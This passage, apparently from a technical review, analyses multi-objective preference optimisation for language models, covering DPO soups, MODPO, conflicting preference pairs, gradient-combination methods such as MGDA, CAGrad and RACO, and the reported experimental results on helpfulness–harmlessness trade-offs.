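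Most datasets don't label each pair many times. If each objective labels this pair once, the labels conflict 72% of the time, and the target margin is then 0. Another 26% of the time, both labels favour the cautious answer, so the objectives appear to agree. A model may still average over the labels of many similar pairs, so its margin could come near −0.51 in practice.

More careful labeling does not solve the problem. If annotators voted and the dataset kept only the majority's choice, the labels on this pair would conflict almost every time, and the target would be 0. The same happens when researchers derive pairs from scores, as they do with HelpSteer, because a one-point lead and a four-point lead both become a single win. The original scores record the size of the gap, but the DPO loss does not use it.

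### DPO soups

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) introduced parameter averaging for several rewards in *Rewarded soups*. They make a copy of one fine-tuned model for each reward, train each copy on its own reward with reinforcement learning, then average the copies' parameters. The averaging weights can be chosen after training, so two training runs are enough for any number of trade-offs between two rewards. The usual alternative, reinforcement learning on a weighted combination of the rewards, needs a new run for every trade-off.

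A language model's output is not a linear function of its parameters, so there is no obvious reason that averaging parameters should work. Rame and colleagues rely on two working hypotheses. The first is that the averaged model scores at least as well on every reward as the weighted average of the specialists' scores. For example, if two specialists scored 8 and 2 on helpfulness, the equal average of their parameters would score at least 5. The second is that the averaged models form a Pareto front. The researchers prove that both hypotheses hold approximately if the rewards are quadratic functions of the parameters and curve along the same axes. They consider this a reasonable approximation when the specialists' parameters stay close together, which starting from the same pre-trained model encourages. Earlier work had found that averaging fails for networks trained from scratch.

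In experiments with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, one reward model scored summaries for completeness and another for factuality. The averaged models scored above the straight line between the two specialists' scores. Their Pareto front was slightly worse than the one from training on weighted rewards for news articles, and slightly better for Reddit posts.

Zhou and colleagues replaced the reinforcement learning with DPO to obtain DPO soups, which changes how conflicts arise. A specialist in *Rewarded soups* learns from its own responses, some of which may do well on both rewards. In DPO soups, both specialists learn from the same fixed pairs and receive opposite labels on a conflicting pair.

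Each specialist trains on only one objective's labels, so its own training contains no contradiction between objectives. Averaging the parameters then combines the opposed updates. After one step of plain gradient descent from the shared starting point, the helpfulness specialist has moved along A + C and the harmlessness specialist along A − C. Their weighted average has moved along A + (w₁ − w₂)C, exactly as in loss weighting. In the example with lengths 3 and 4, each specialist moves a distance of 5, but their equally weighted average moves only 3. Optimisers such as AdamW, which Tsoi and Dönmez used, rescale the updates, so the cancellation is less exact in real training.

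After that the methods differ. Each specialist can keep raising its own margin because its data contains no opposing labels. Suppose the specialists reach margins of +3 and −3 on the drain pair. If margins change roughly linearly with the parameters, the averaged model has a margin of 0 at equal weights and 1.8 at weights of 0.8 and 0.2. If the specialists trained until they reached +6 and −6, the margin at 0.8 and 0.2 would be 3.6. With loss weighting, the target margin would be 1.39 in both cases. The same preference weights therefore produce different margins in the two methods, and in DPO soups the margin also depends on how long the specialists train.

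DPO soups has an advantage over loss weighting when each pair has many noisy labels. Each specialist's margin would settle at the true reward gap for its own objective, which is +1 for helpfulness and −4 for harmlessness. If margins are close to linear in the parameters, DPO soups with equal weights would average these gaps to give the ideal margin of −1.5, whereas loss weighting averages probabilities.

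Conflicting pairs make that condition harder to meet. The contribution A moves both specialists in the same direction and C moves them apart, so after the first step the distance between them is proportional to the length of C and does not depend on A. The more the conflicting pairs reinforce one another, the further the specialists separate, and the less reason there is to expect that averaging their parameters will average their behaviour. Averaging may not be reliable even for models trained on similar goals. Tsoi and Dönmez merged pairs of MODPO models they had trained at neighbouring preference weights, and the merged models did not consistently match a model trained directly at the weight in between.

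### MODPO

MODPO uses the labels of only one objective. For the other it uses a reward model, which supplies the size of the gap between two responses as well as its sign. Zhou and colleagues derive the loss from the ideal model for the weighted reward. Let w be the weight on helpfulness, and let d be the difference between the log-ratios of the response that won on helpfulness and the one that lost, so that βd is the margin. Let m be the harmlessness reward of the helpfulness winner minus that of the loser. In the ideal model the margin equals the weighted reward gap:

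βd = w · (helpfulness gap) + (1 − w) · m

Solving for the helpfulness gap gives the number that belongs in the Bradley-Terry model for the helpfulness labels. Tsoi and Dönmez write it as

z = (1/w)(βd − (1 − w)m)

and the loss is −log σ(z). When w is 1, this is the ordinary DPO loss. When w is 0, the formula divides by zero, but the reward model can take over. In their safety experiments, Zhou and colleagues trained the reward model for harmlessness with DPO, so it is itself a language model optimised for harmlessness alone.

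The gradient again pushes the helpfulness winner's probability up and the loser's down, with a strength proportional to (1/w) · σ(−z). The table gives the sigmoid factor σ(−z) for equal weights at the start of training, when d is 0.

| Reward gap m | Harmlessness prefers | z | Loss | Sigmoid factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | the helpfulness loser (conflicting pair) | 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 0 | neither response | 0 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
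| 4 | the helpfulness winner (agreeing pair) | −4 | 4.018 | 0.982 |

At the start of training, a strongly conflicting pair has almost no effect, while a strongly agreeing pair has nearly the largest possible effect, about 55 times as great. MODPO reduces the influence of conflicting pairs without removing them from the data. The reduction depends on the weight w. With a gap of −4, the factor rises to 0.27 when w is 0.8 and is almost zero when w is 0.2. Tsoi and Dönmez reversed the sign of m to train models to give shorter responses instead of longer ones, which swaps the first and last rows of the table.

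On a single labeled pair, however, MODPO never pushes towards the response that lost on helpfulness, because the factor σ(−z) can become very small but not negative. In the drain example, training still pushes weakly towards the detailed answer even if harmlessness has nearly all the weight. With loss weighting, at 0.2 for helpfulness and 0.8 for harmlessness, the loss would instead be lowest at a margin of −1.39, which favours the cautious answer.

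MODPO can reach the ideal margin only if some helpfulness labels favour the cautious answer. If the detailed answer leads by 1 on helpfulness, about 27% of repeated labels would do so. For those labels the cautious answer is the winner, so m becomes +4 and the factor is 0.982. The average push towards the cautious answer is then 0.27 · 0.982, or 0.26, compared with 0.73 · 0.018, or 0.01, towards the detailed one. The margin falls until it settles at the ideal value of −1.5. Zhou and colleagues prove in general that MODPO has the same optimum as reinforcement learning on the weighted reward.

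This result depends on noise in the labels, because under the Bradley-Terry model a response that always wins is infinitely better. The low agreement among BeaverTails annotators suggests that real labels contain plenty of noise. But with one label per pair, the opposite labels have to come from other, similar pairs. If helpfulness labels consistently favoured one type of answer, such as detailed instructions for risky tasks, MODPO would have few examples of the reverse to learn from.

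Zhou and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the preference labels are random, so the reward model alone determines what the language model learns. They use this to apply MODPO when no objective has preference data. Mistakes in the reward model then pass directly into the result. If the reward model scored the harmlessness gap in the drain example as −8 instead of −4, the margin would settle at −3.5 instead of −1.5.

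The size of the gap is hard to learn when the reward model has only binary labels. A DPO-trained reward model can keep widening its margin m on a pair it has seen once, so m may reflect how long the model trained as well as how harmful the answer is. Scores from another source avoid this problem. Zhou and colleagues used existing reward models for relevance, factual accuracy and completeness in their experiments on long-form question answering. Two of these models had learned from errors that annotators marked in the text.

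In the safety experiments with simulated labels, MODPO produced a better front than both DPO soups and loss weighting. Zhou and colleagues attribute part of its lead over loss weighting to learning one objective at a time instead of two sets of noisy labels at once. Averaging probabilities may also explain part of the lead, but they did not test either explanation separately. They varied the reward model by training it on harmlessness or helpfulness labels and giving it either the DPO form or a conventional one. The three versions performed similarly, and none had a front that lay entirely outside the others.

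## How strong the evidence of harm is

In theory, opposite labels on the same pair can cancel out or hinder a model's training. Li and colleagues tested their effect in practice by training models on data with different shares of conflicting pairs.

### Training with more and fewer conflicts

The researchers drew equal-sized subsets in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of the pairs were conflicting. They used the helpfulness and harmlessness labels from BeaverTails and the correctness and verbosity labels from HelpSteer. They trained Alpaca-7B on the subsets with both DPO soups and MODPO and compared the resulting Pareto fronts. They repeated the DPO soups runs on BeaverTails with a fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B.

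The fronts moved downwards as the conflict rate rose, with both methods and on both datasets. Averaged over the preference weights, scores fell on all four objectives, more for helpfulness and harmlessness than for correctness and verbosity. With DPO soups and 90% conflicting pairs, the front came close to the model's scores before preference training. LLaMA-2-7B scored higher than Alpaca-7B on both objectives but declined in the same way.

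One drawback of fewer conflicts was a narrower range of trade-offs, so changing the preference weights made less difference to the model's scores. Li and colleagues conjecture that controlling the conflict rate makes the data less varied, which keeps single objectives from reaching their highest scores.

The narrowing also has a simpler explanation. In the subset without conflicts, the two objectives have identical labels, so the data contain no information about how they differ. The two specialists in DPO soups therefore train on the same data and should end up nearly the same, which would shrink the front almost to a point. MODPO should behave similarly, because its reward model and its main loss use the same labels.

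### Harm or missing signal

Li and colleagues attribute the decline to contradictory training targets. But because the subsets were all the same size, each added conflicting pair replaced an agreeing one. If a subset had 1,000 pairs, the number of agreeing pairs would fall from 1,000 to 700, 400 and then 100.

Scores would probably fall even if the conflicting pairs had no effect. Opposite labels with equal weights cancel at first, so the subset with 90% conflicts has roughly the effect of 100 agreeing pairs. A model trained on so few pairs would stay near its starting point, which is where Li and colleagues found the DPO soups front.

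The two ends of a DPO soups front provide a further check. At a preference weight of 1 for helpfulness, the model is the helpfulness specialist, which trains on the same number of labels in every subset and never on opposing ones. If its helpfulness score falls as conflicts increase, opposed gradients cannot be the reason. The whole front is described as moving closer to the starting model, which suggests that the scores at the ends fell too. If they did, something other than opposed gradients lowered them.

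Labeling errors are one possible explanation. Suppose that two objectives always have the same true winner and that each label is independently wrong 10% of the time. When the labels agree, the helpfulness label is wrong only about 1% of the time, because both labels would have to be wrong. When they conflict, exactly one label is wrong, so the helpfulness label is wrong half the time. Choosing conflicting pairs therefore also selects for bad labels, and a specialist learns less from them even when it trains on one objective alone. Real conflicts between objectives would weaken this effect, but the low agreement among BeaverTails annotators suggests it is not negligible.

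A specialist's score on the other objective should fall for a different reason. In the subset with 90% conflicts, nine out of ten helpfulness labels favour the less harmless answer, so the helpfulness specialist learns to be less harmless. In the subset without conflicts, the helpfulness labels also favour the more harmless answer, so the specialist learns both qualities. The averages over preference weights combine this effect with any loss on the objective a specialist was trained for.

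A better control would keep the agreeing pairs fixed and vary only the conflicting ones. For example, one model could be trained on 100 agreeing pairs and another on the same 100 plus 900 conflicting pairs, with the same number of updates on the agreeing pairs. A lower score for the second model would mean the conflicting pairs do harm, while similar scores would mean the decline in the original experiment was due to having fewer agreeing pairs. Comparing each specialist's score on its own objective would help separate the effect of opposed gradients from that of poor labels.

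### Changing only the weight of conflicting pairs

Liu and Yan (2026), in *When Scores Conflict with Preferences*, ran an experiment closer to this control. They studied conflicts between a preference label and a separate score for each response, such as its length or whether its answer is correct. A pair conflicts if the preferred response has the worse score, and pairs with equal scores count as agreeing. They trained each model only on the preference labels, so it resembles a single specialist in DPO soups, and the score corresponds to the objective that specialist is not trained on.

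The researchers trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO on six datasets. They kept all agreeing pairs at full weight and gave the conflicting pairs an average weight of 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 1, where 1 is ordinary DPO. They then calculated how each model divided its probability between the two responses in a training pair, and the average length, chance of an incorrect answer or measure of unsafety that this division implied. Drift is the change in that average from the reference model.

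| Dataset | Cost | Conflict rate | Drift with conflicting pairs at weight 0 | Drift with conflicting pairs at weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | length in characters | 57% | −46 | +20 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | chance of error | 71% | −0.138 | +0.059 |
| ARC (science questions) | chance of error | 58% | −0.116 | +0.019 |
| Math-Calc (built from GSM8K) | chance of error | 56% | −0.136 | +0.026 |
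| TL;DR (Reddit summaries) | length in characters | 58% | −5.1 | +1.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | based on safety score | 2.5% | −0.004 | −0.003 |

On the first five datasets, drift rose with every increase in the weight of the conflicting pairs. The agreeing pairs stayed the same, so missing signal cannot explain the rise. The conflicting pairs themselves pushed the model towards longer or less accurate responses.

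The conflicting pairs also taught the model the preference it was being trained on. On HelpSteer2, the average probability of the preferred response was 0.454 before training, 0.489 after training without the conflicting pairs, and 0.566 after training with them at full weight. On GSM8K, training without the conflicting pairs raised this probability from 0.351 to 0.358, while ordinary DPO raised it to 0.453. The conflicting pairs therefore harmed one quality but improved another, whereas Li and colleagues found lower average scores on both objectives.

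The experiment is a limited test of multi-objective training. The models never trained on opposite labels for the same pair, so the experiment does not measure what happens when such labels cancel. Liu and Yan also calculated drift from existing responses to the training prompts, not from text that the trained models wrote. The size of the drift is uncertain, because they report +20 characters for ordinary DPO on HelpSteer2 in this experiment but +59 in their comparison of methods, even though the probability for the preferred response is 0.566 in both.

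### Predicting trade-offs before training

If conflicts in the data produce trade-offs in the trained model, developers might be able to predict those trade-offs before training. Liu and Yan propose a diagnostic based on the size of the conflicts as well as their number. Let p be the conflict rate, and let the cost gap be the difference in cost between the two responses in a pair. Their diagnostic is

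ρ* = [(1 − p) × average cost gap in agreeing pairs] / [p × average cost gap in conflicting pairs]

All pairs have the same learning weight at the start of DPO training. If learning a pair also changes the model's expected cost in proportion to the pair's cost gap, the effects can be summed. The ratio's numerator is then the total reduction in cost from agreeing pairs, and its denominator is the total increase from conflicting pairs. If the ratio is below 1, we would expect ordinary DPO to raise the cost.

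Suppose the preferred response is 100 characters shorter in three pairs and 300 characters longer in two others. For length, the diagnostic is 300/600, or 0.5, so it predicts longer responses even though three of the five pairs favor shorter ones.

The diagnostic correctly predicted whether the cost would rise on all six datasets. It was between 0.40 and 0.80 on the five where the cost rose, and at least 1 on PKU-SafeRLHF, where it did not. But checking whether the conflict rate was above 50% would have given the same six predictions. For the three datasets with correctness as the cost, the diagnostic also matches (1 − p)/p to within rounding, so the cost gaps added almost nothing. PKU-SafeRLHF is also an easy case, since changing the weight of 2.5% of the pairs can hardly affect training. A harder test would use datasets with many small conflicts or a few large ones, where the two rules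 would disagree.

The diagnostic is also meant to estimate how far developers need to reduce the weight of conflicting pairs to stop the drift. On HelpSteer2 it estimated 0.71, close to the measured value of about 0.76. On the other four datasets it was too high, by 0.30 on Math-Calc (0.80 against about 0.50) and by 0.11 to 0.16 on the other three. Weights set this way would therefore leave some drift. One reason is that the balance changes during training. When Liu and Yan recalculated the diagnostic for HelpSteer2 with the learning weights late in an ordinary DPO run, it had fallen to 0.60.

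They used the diagnostic to set the weights in their own training method, which also adjusts the margins during training. On HelpSteer2, the method reduced the drift from +59 to +18.7 characters. A language model judge then compared the method's responses with those from ordinary DPO on 7,220 prompts. The new method won 14.1% of the comparisons, lost 10.5% and tied 75.5%. So removing about two thirds of the drift made little difference to overall quality, as far as this judge could detect.

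Tsoi and Dönmez tested whether two measurements predict if MODPO will improve two objectives together. The first is the conflict rate. The second is the correlation between scores on the two objectives, measured on the reference model's responses to 400 held-out prompts, one per prompt. They scored the responses with ArmoRM, a reward model that scores several qualities separately. A low conflict rate and a high correlation should both predict joint improvement.

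The researchers paired helpfulness, always the first objective, with one of four other qualities in HelpSteer or three in UltraFeedback, for seven pairs in total. For verbosity, they trained some models to give longer responses and others to give shorter ones. They trained MODPO at five or six weights per setting, starting from LLaMA-2-7B for HelpSteer and Alpaca-7B for UltraFeedback, and compared each model with its reference model.

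The table shows the number of weights at which a model's mean scores were better than the reference model's on both objectives. The last column comes from a second round of generation that used measures to reduce repetition.

| Dataset and second objective | Conflict rate | Score correlation | Both better, ordinary generation | Both better, repetition control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer, correctness | 2.7% | 0.98 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
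| HelpSteer, coherence | 6.7% | 0.91 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| HelpSteer, complexity | 20.2% | 0.10 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| HelpSteer, more verbosity | 22.6% | −0.16 | 1 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| HelpSteer, less verbosity | 77.4% | 0.16 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| UltraFeedback, instruction-following | 16.4% | 0.88 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| UltraFeedback, honesty | 18.1% | 0.85 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| UltraFeedback, truthfulness | 19.2% | 0.81 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

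Tsoi and Dönmez report fewer joint improvements with ordinary generation, two of five for complexity and none for less verbosity. They probably left out gains within the margin of error, since some of the differences in means are tiny.

With ordinary generation, the predictions worked fairly well on HelpSteer. Training with weights of 0.1 on helpfulness and 0.9 on correctness raised helpfulness from 0.621 to 0.702 and correctness from 0.636 to 0.706. These are large changes for ArmoRM scores, which ranged from about 0.3 to 0.8 in the study. Training for shorter responses produced a clear trade-off with helpfulness. At a weight of 0.1 on helpfulness, verbosity fell from 0.420 to 0.282, but helpfulness also fell, to 0.573. At a weight of 0.9, helpfulness rose to 0.690 and verbosity to 0.547.

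Success with correctness and coherence is not a demanding test, because HelpSteer's helpfulness score is an overall judgment that already takes both into account. For verbosity, the two measurements contradicted each other. In the training pairs, longer responses usually scored higher on helpfulness, but among the reference model's responses, those with higher verbosity scores tended to score slightly lower on helpfulness. The conflict rate better predicted the trade-off between helpfulness and shorter responses.

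On UltraFeedback, both measurements predicted that the two objectives would improve together, but this did not happen at any weight. Truthfulness fell from 0.602 to between 0.419 and 0.507. In a trade-off, one objective should gain as the other loses, but in the runs for honesty and instruction-following, helpfulness also fell at every weight. Conflict between the objectives is therefore a poor explanation on its own for why these models got worse at both.

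### Length and repetition

The UltraFeedback models wrote very long, repetitive responses. Their average response length ranged from 599 to 972 words, compared with 234 for the reference model. Between 89% and 97% of their responses repeated at least one sequence of four words, compared with 48% for the reference model. The researchers used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token and can easily get stuck in a loop.

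Tsoi and Dönmez therefore regenerated the responses from the same models, this time penalizing repeated tokens and blocking repeated four-token sequences. On UltraFeedback, the trained models' responses became 59% shorter on average, and their mean score rose by 0.137 on helpfulness and by 0.125 on the second objective. On HelpSteer, responses became 49% shorter, but the average scores changed by less than 0.01.

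Much of the apparent conflict on UltraFeedback depended on how the models generated text. With repetition control, models trained for honesty or instruction-following beat the reference model on both objectives at every weight. Tsoi and Dönmez conclude that the results became much more consistent with the two measurements. Truthfulness remained an exception, staying below the reference model's 0.595 at every weight although helpfulness rose by at least 0.10.

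The score correlation was also a worse predictor on HelpSteer of whether two qualities would improve together. Helpfulness and verbosity improved together at all six weights, even though their correlation was −0.16. On UltraFeedback, helpfulness and truthfulness had a correlation of 0.81 but never improved together. The conflict rate hardly distinguishes the two pairs either, at 22.6% for the first and 19.2% for the second.

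It is unclear why the UltraFeedback scores rose. ArmoRM may penalise repetition more than a person would, or the new responses may have been better, since their wording and content changed as well as their length. Repetition doesn't always lower the scores. The HelpSteer models trained for more verbosity also repeated themselves in more than 80% of responses, but their scores changed by less than 0.04 when repetition control made the responses 63% shorter. However, the repetition measure counts a response with one repeated phrase the same as one that loops for hundreds of words.

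Even with repetition control, the trained models averaged 270 to 397 words per response on UltraFeedback, compared with 114 for the reference model. If ArmoRM rewards length itself, some of the joint improvement could come from the longer responses. ArmoRM's training data also included both HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. Tsoi and Dönmez call for an independent evaluator to settle the question.

The study cannot establish whether human labels make the measurements more reliable than GPT-4 labels do, because the two datasets contain different prompts and the researchers used a different base model for each. MODPO training also differed in length, with 1,000 steps on HelpSteer and 400 on UltraFeedback. At eight pairs per step, the UltraFeedback models saw only about 3,200 of roughly 345,000 training pairs.

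Changing the length limit on training examples could also alter the outcome without increasing the conflict rate. The conflict rate for helpfulness and correctness was 2.2% at 512 tokens and 2.7% at 2,048 tokens, but the models improved on both objectives at only three of six weights with the shorter limit, compared with all five with the longer one. The shorter limit also left far fewer training pairs, and most of the models trained with it gave longer responses.

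Tsoi and Dönmez also varied the conflict rate directly. They kept the helpfulness pairs the same but trained MODPO's reward model for the second objective on only conflicting pairs or only agreeing ones. When the second objective was instruction-following on UltraFeedback and helpfulness had a weight of 0.1, training on agreeing pairs gave scores of 0.451 for helpfulness and 0.475 for instruction-following. Training on conflicting pairs gave 0.412 and 0.511, the expected shift towards instruction-following. But it also reduced the average response from 676 to 212 words, which could have affected both scores. Tsoi and Dönmez treat these results as descriptive because the two sets of pairs differed in size and composition.

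With only one training run per model, chance may explain some of the smaller differences. A separate set of MODPO runs on BeaverTails, scored with the same Beaver reward and cost models that Li and colleagues used, shows roughly how large such differences can be. The trade-off was strong overall, with the helpfulness reward rising from −2.24 to 8.48 and the harm cost from −2.37 to 13.20 as the helpfulness weight went from 0 to 1. Yet the model trained at 0.7 was worse on both measures than the one trained at 0.6, with a reward of 3.54 against 4.47 and a cost of 10.58 against 9.86. The model at 0.9 was also worse on both than the one at 0.8. A gap of about one point between two fronts on these scales could therefore be chance unless it persists when researchers repeat the training.

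## Combining the objectives' gradients differently

Loss weighting adds the objectives' gradients in fixed proportions. Several methods keep the same data and DPO losses but use a new combination of gradients at each training step, to seek an update that lowers all the losses at once. Most of these ideas come from multi-task learning, in which one network learns several tasks.

### Common descent directions and Pareto-critical points

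Each training step subtracts a small multiple of an update vector u from the model's parameters. A loss with gradient g then falls at a rate of g·u, the dot product of the two vectors. If g·u is positive for every objective, all the losses fall, and −u is called a common descent direction.

A point is Pareto-critical if it has no common descent direction. Equivalently, some weighted average of the objectives' gradients, with nonnegative weights that sum to one, is zero there. Every Pareto-optimal point is Pareto-critical, because otherwise a small step would lower all the losses.

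The reverse isn't true, because the gradients describe only the immediate surroundings of a point. Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska (2026), in *MGDA-Decoupled*, use a test problem that makes this easy to see. It has two parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, and two losses:

L₁ = θ₁² + (θ₂ − 1)²

L₂ = 20 · [exp((θ₁² + θ₂² − 1)²) − 1]

L₂ is zero everywhere on the circle of radius 1. At (1, 0), which lies on that circle, L₁ is 2. No step from there can lower L₂, so the point is Pareto-critical. But both losses are zero at (0, 1), which therefore dominates (1, 0).

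### MGDA and CAGrad

The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which Désidéri published in 2012, considers every weighted average of the gradients and uses the shortest one as the update. For a given step length, this direction gives the largest possible decrease to whichever loss falls least. For two gradients that oppose each other, the weight on the first is

(|g₂|² − g₁·g₂) / |g₁ − g₂|²

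In the earlier example batch, the agreeing pairs contribute a vector A of length 3, and the conflicting pairs contribute a vector C of length 4 at right angles to A. The helpfulness gradient A + C is then (3, 4), and the harmlessness gradient A − C is (3, −4). The formula gives a weight of (25 + 7)/64, or 0.5, so the update is (3, 0), which is A, the part on which the objectives agree. The calculation does not use the user's preference weights.

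MGDA also gives more weight to whichever objective has the shorter gradient. If the harmlessness gradient shrank to (0.6, −0.8), its weight would rise to 0.92 and the update would be only (0.8, −0.4). An objective that is nearly optimised can therefore slow progress on the others. MGDA stalled near the circle for this reason in the test problem of Vári-Kakas and colleagues.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021) proposed a compromise called CAGrad in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*. It starts from the average gradient g₀ and allows any update within a distance of c·|g₀| from it, where c is a constant. Among those updates, it picks the one that makes the smallest gain across the objectives as large as possible. When c is 0, this is ordinary gradient descent on the average loss, and as c grows without limit, the update's direction approaches MGDA's. MGDA can stop at any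 Pareto-critical point, so the trade-off it reaches depends heavily on where training starts. Liu and colleagues prove that CAGrad, with c below 1, instead approaches points where the gradient of the average loss is zero.

Preference weights can be included by replacing the average gradient with a weighted one. The table shows the results of applying the methods to the same batch, with weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness. The last row shows the clipped version of CAGrad described below.

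| Method | Update | Made up of | Change in helpfulness loss | Change in harmlessness loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss weighting | (3, 2.4) | A + 0.60C | −18.6 | +0.6 |
| MGDA | (3, 0) | A | −9.0 | −9.0 |
| CAGrad, c = 0.4 | (3.92, 1.17) | 1.31A + 0.29C | −16.4 | −7.1 |
| CAGrad, c = 0.8 | (4.92, 0) | 1.64A | −14.8 | −14.8 |
| Clipped CAGrad, c = 0.8 | (5.20, 0.26) | 1.73A + 0.06C | −16.6 | −14.6 |

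Unlike loss weighting, the other methods reduce the share of C in the update, which lowers both losses here. The CAGrad updates are also longer than the weighted gradient, which makes some of their decreases larger.

### RACO, step by step

RACO, short for Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives, is the method that Chen and colleagues built on CAGrad. The user supplies a preference weight wᵢ for each objective, a constant c that is at least 0 and below 1, and a step size η. Each training step then runs as follows:

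1. Draw a batch of preference pairs and compute the DPO loss and gradient gᵢ for each objective.
2. Compute the weighted gradient g₀ = Σ wᵢgᵢ, which is the loss-weighting update.
3. Find correction weights pᵢ, which sum to one and are not negative, that minimise G·g₀ + c·|g₀|·|G|, where G = Σ pᵢgᵢ.
4. Clip each correction weight to the user's preference weight: p̃ᵢ = min(pᵢ, wᵢ).
5. Form the clipped correction G̃ = Σ p̃ᵢgᵢ.
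6. Compute the update u = g₀ + c·|g₀|·G̃/|G̃|, or simply g₀ if G̃ is zero.
7. Subtract ηu from the parameters.

The third step solves the CAGrad problem in a form that needs less computation because it has one unknown per objective instead of one per model parameter. For two objectives, it reduces to a quadratic equation. Calculating a separate gradient for each objective takes more computation than this step.

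Without the fourth step, the method would be CAGrad with a weighted gradient. Chen and colleagues added the clipping because the correction protects the objective that gains least, which is often the one the user cares about least. In the example with c at 0.8, the correction weights are 0.03 for helpfulness and 0.97 for harmlessness, almost the reverse of the user's preferences. Clipping lowers the harmlessness weight to 0.2 and leaves the helpfulness weight unchanged.

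This limit restricts the correction less than it appears to, because the sixth step rescales the correction to a fixed length. Only the ratio of the clipped weights matters, and harmlessness still has 86% of their total. When c is 0.4, all the correction weight falls on harmlessness, so clipping that weight from 1 to 0.2 does not change the correction.

### The convergence theorem

The main theorem assumes that the gradients cannot change arbitrarily fast from one point to the next and that the step size is small enough. The gradient of the weighted loss then shrinks towards zero, and any point that training settles on is both a critical point of the weighted loss and Pareto-critical. After T steps, the smallest squared length of that gradient so far is at most

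2L_w(θ₀) / (η(1 − c²)T)

where L_w(θ₀) is the weighted loss at the start.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a Pareto-critical point need not be Pareto-optimal, and that the proof assumes exact gradients, whereas real training estimates them from small batches. They also note that the theorem doesn't cover how many preference pairs training needs or how well the model will do on new prompts.

The theorem also doesn't show that RACO has an advantage over loss weighting. Loss weighting is the case where c is 0, and the theorem's bound is tightest there. At c = 0.8, the bound is 2.8 times as large. Both methods approach critical points of the same weighted loss, so they can differ only in which of these points they approach and how close they get before training stops.

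However, the path an optimizer takes can affect where it ends up. On a two-parameter test problem with a steep valley, Liu and colleagues found that gradient descent on the average loss got stuck from two of five starting points, while CAGrad reached the Pareto front from all five. It is unclear whether DPO training of language models runs into similar valleys.

A second theorem shows that, with two objectives, RACO's clipping makes the guaranteed decrease in the weighted loss at each step at least as large as it is with unclipped CAGrad. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a small example in which the two objectives have weights of 0.05 and 0.95. After 100 steps, the weighted loss was 0.27 with unclipped CAGrad, 0.22 with clipping and 0.20 with plain loss weighting. Clipping also protected the minor objective less than unclipped CAGrad did. The first step of unclipped CAGrad lowered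 both losses, but the first clipped step raised the minor objective's loss from 1.41 to 1.51, a larger increase than with loss weighting.

### What no combination can change

A single conflicting pair has no common descent direction, because its two gradients point in opposite directions. MGDA would not move the model on the drain pair alone, since some weighting of the two gradients always cancels them. RACO would move the model in the same direction as loss weighting, but with a step shorter by the fraction c, so the model would approach the same margin, log(w₁/w₂), more slowly.

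Any joint improvement has to come from other pairs, which affect the drain pair through shared parameters. Agreeing pairs are the obvious source, but conflicting pairs can also provide some if their margins are uneven. The small example from Chen and colleagues illustrates this with two conflicting pairs and no agreeing ones. On one pair, the starting model strongly favours the second objective, so the second has little room to improve and the first has a lot. On the other pair, the two objectives have equal room to improve. Both average losses can then fall if the model shifts toward the first objective on the first pair and toward the second objective on the other. At the start of real DPO training, all margins are zero, so this exchange isn't available.

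### RACO's results

Chen and colleagues compared RACO with loss weighting and with AMoPO, a 2025 method that adjusts the loss weights during training. Their first experiment used the 92,858 pairs of Reddit summaries, with quality and conciseness as objectives. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at five preference weights between 0.2 and 0.8.

With unequal weights, RACO improved both objectives, while AMoPO and loss weighting generally improved only the more heavily weighted one. On Llama with a weight of 0.8 on quality, all three methods improved quality, but only RACO also improved conciseness. RACO's Pareto front was the outermost on both models.

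These scores come from 2,000 held-out pairs, not from summaries that the models wrote. For each objective, the score on a pair is σ(log-probability of the winner − log-probability of the loser). On a conflicting pair, the two objectives' scores always add up to one, because the winner for quality is the loser for conciseness. If the held-out pairs have the same 60% conflict rate as the whole dataset, the two average scores must satisfy

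quality score + conciseness score = 0.6 + 0.8a

where a is the average score on the agreeing pairs. A model that beats another on both objectives must therefore have a higher a. So where RACO came out ahead on both, it had learned the agreeing pairs better, which fits its larger multiple of A in the table above. Longer steps may have contributed too, although optimisers that rescale updates would reduce that effect.

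In a second experiment, one small judge model scored the models' summaries of 2,000 Reddit posts for quality, and another scored them for faithfulness to the post. RACO again had the better Pareto front on both Qwen and Llama, especially at weights of 0.2 and 0.8. This is better evidence that RACO improves what the models write, though it depends on the two judges.

For BeaverTails, the researchers used the instruction-tuned and base versions of Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B. They report that RACO achieved better trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness on all four models, as scored by the Beaver reward and cost models. In one example, from the Gemma base model trained with a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, a user plans to break someone's bicycle brakes. The AMoPO model called this a great plan. The loss-weighting model advised against it but suggested that the owner might be new to bicycle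 maintenance, and the RACO model told the user not to do it because it was illegal.

GPT-5.1 also compared RACO's answers with those of each baseline, under instructions that gave harmlessness priority. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, RACO won between 53% and 77% of the comparisons. At lower weights its results were mixed, and six win rates were below 50%, the lowest 43.37%. All six were for the Qwen base model and the instruction-tuned Gemma, at weights of 0.2 or 0.5.

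Chen and colleagues consider this expected, because at high harmlessness weights RACO traded a little harmlessness for much more helpfulness, and the judge put harmlessness first. But a user who gives harmlessness a weight of 0.8 also puts it first, so RACO may not follow the user's weights as closely as intended.

Chance could also explain many of these results. The researchers give no confidence intervals, but every win rate matches a multiple of 1/166 after rounding, which would fit 83 prompts with ties counted as half a win. With so few prompts, a method equal to its rival could easily score anywhere from 39% to 61%.

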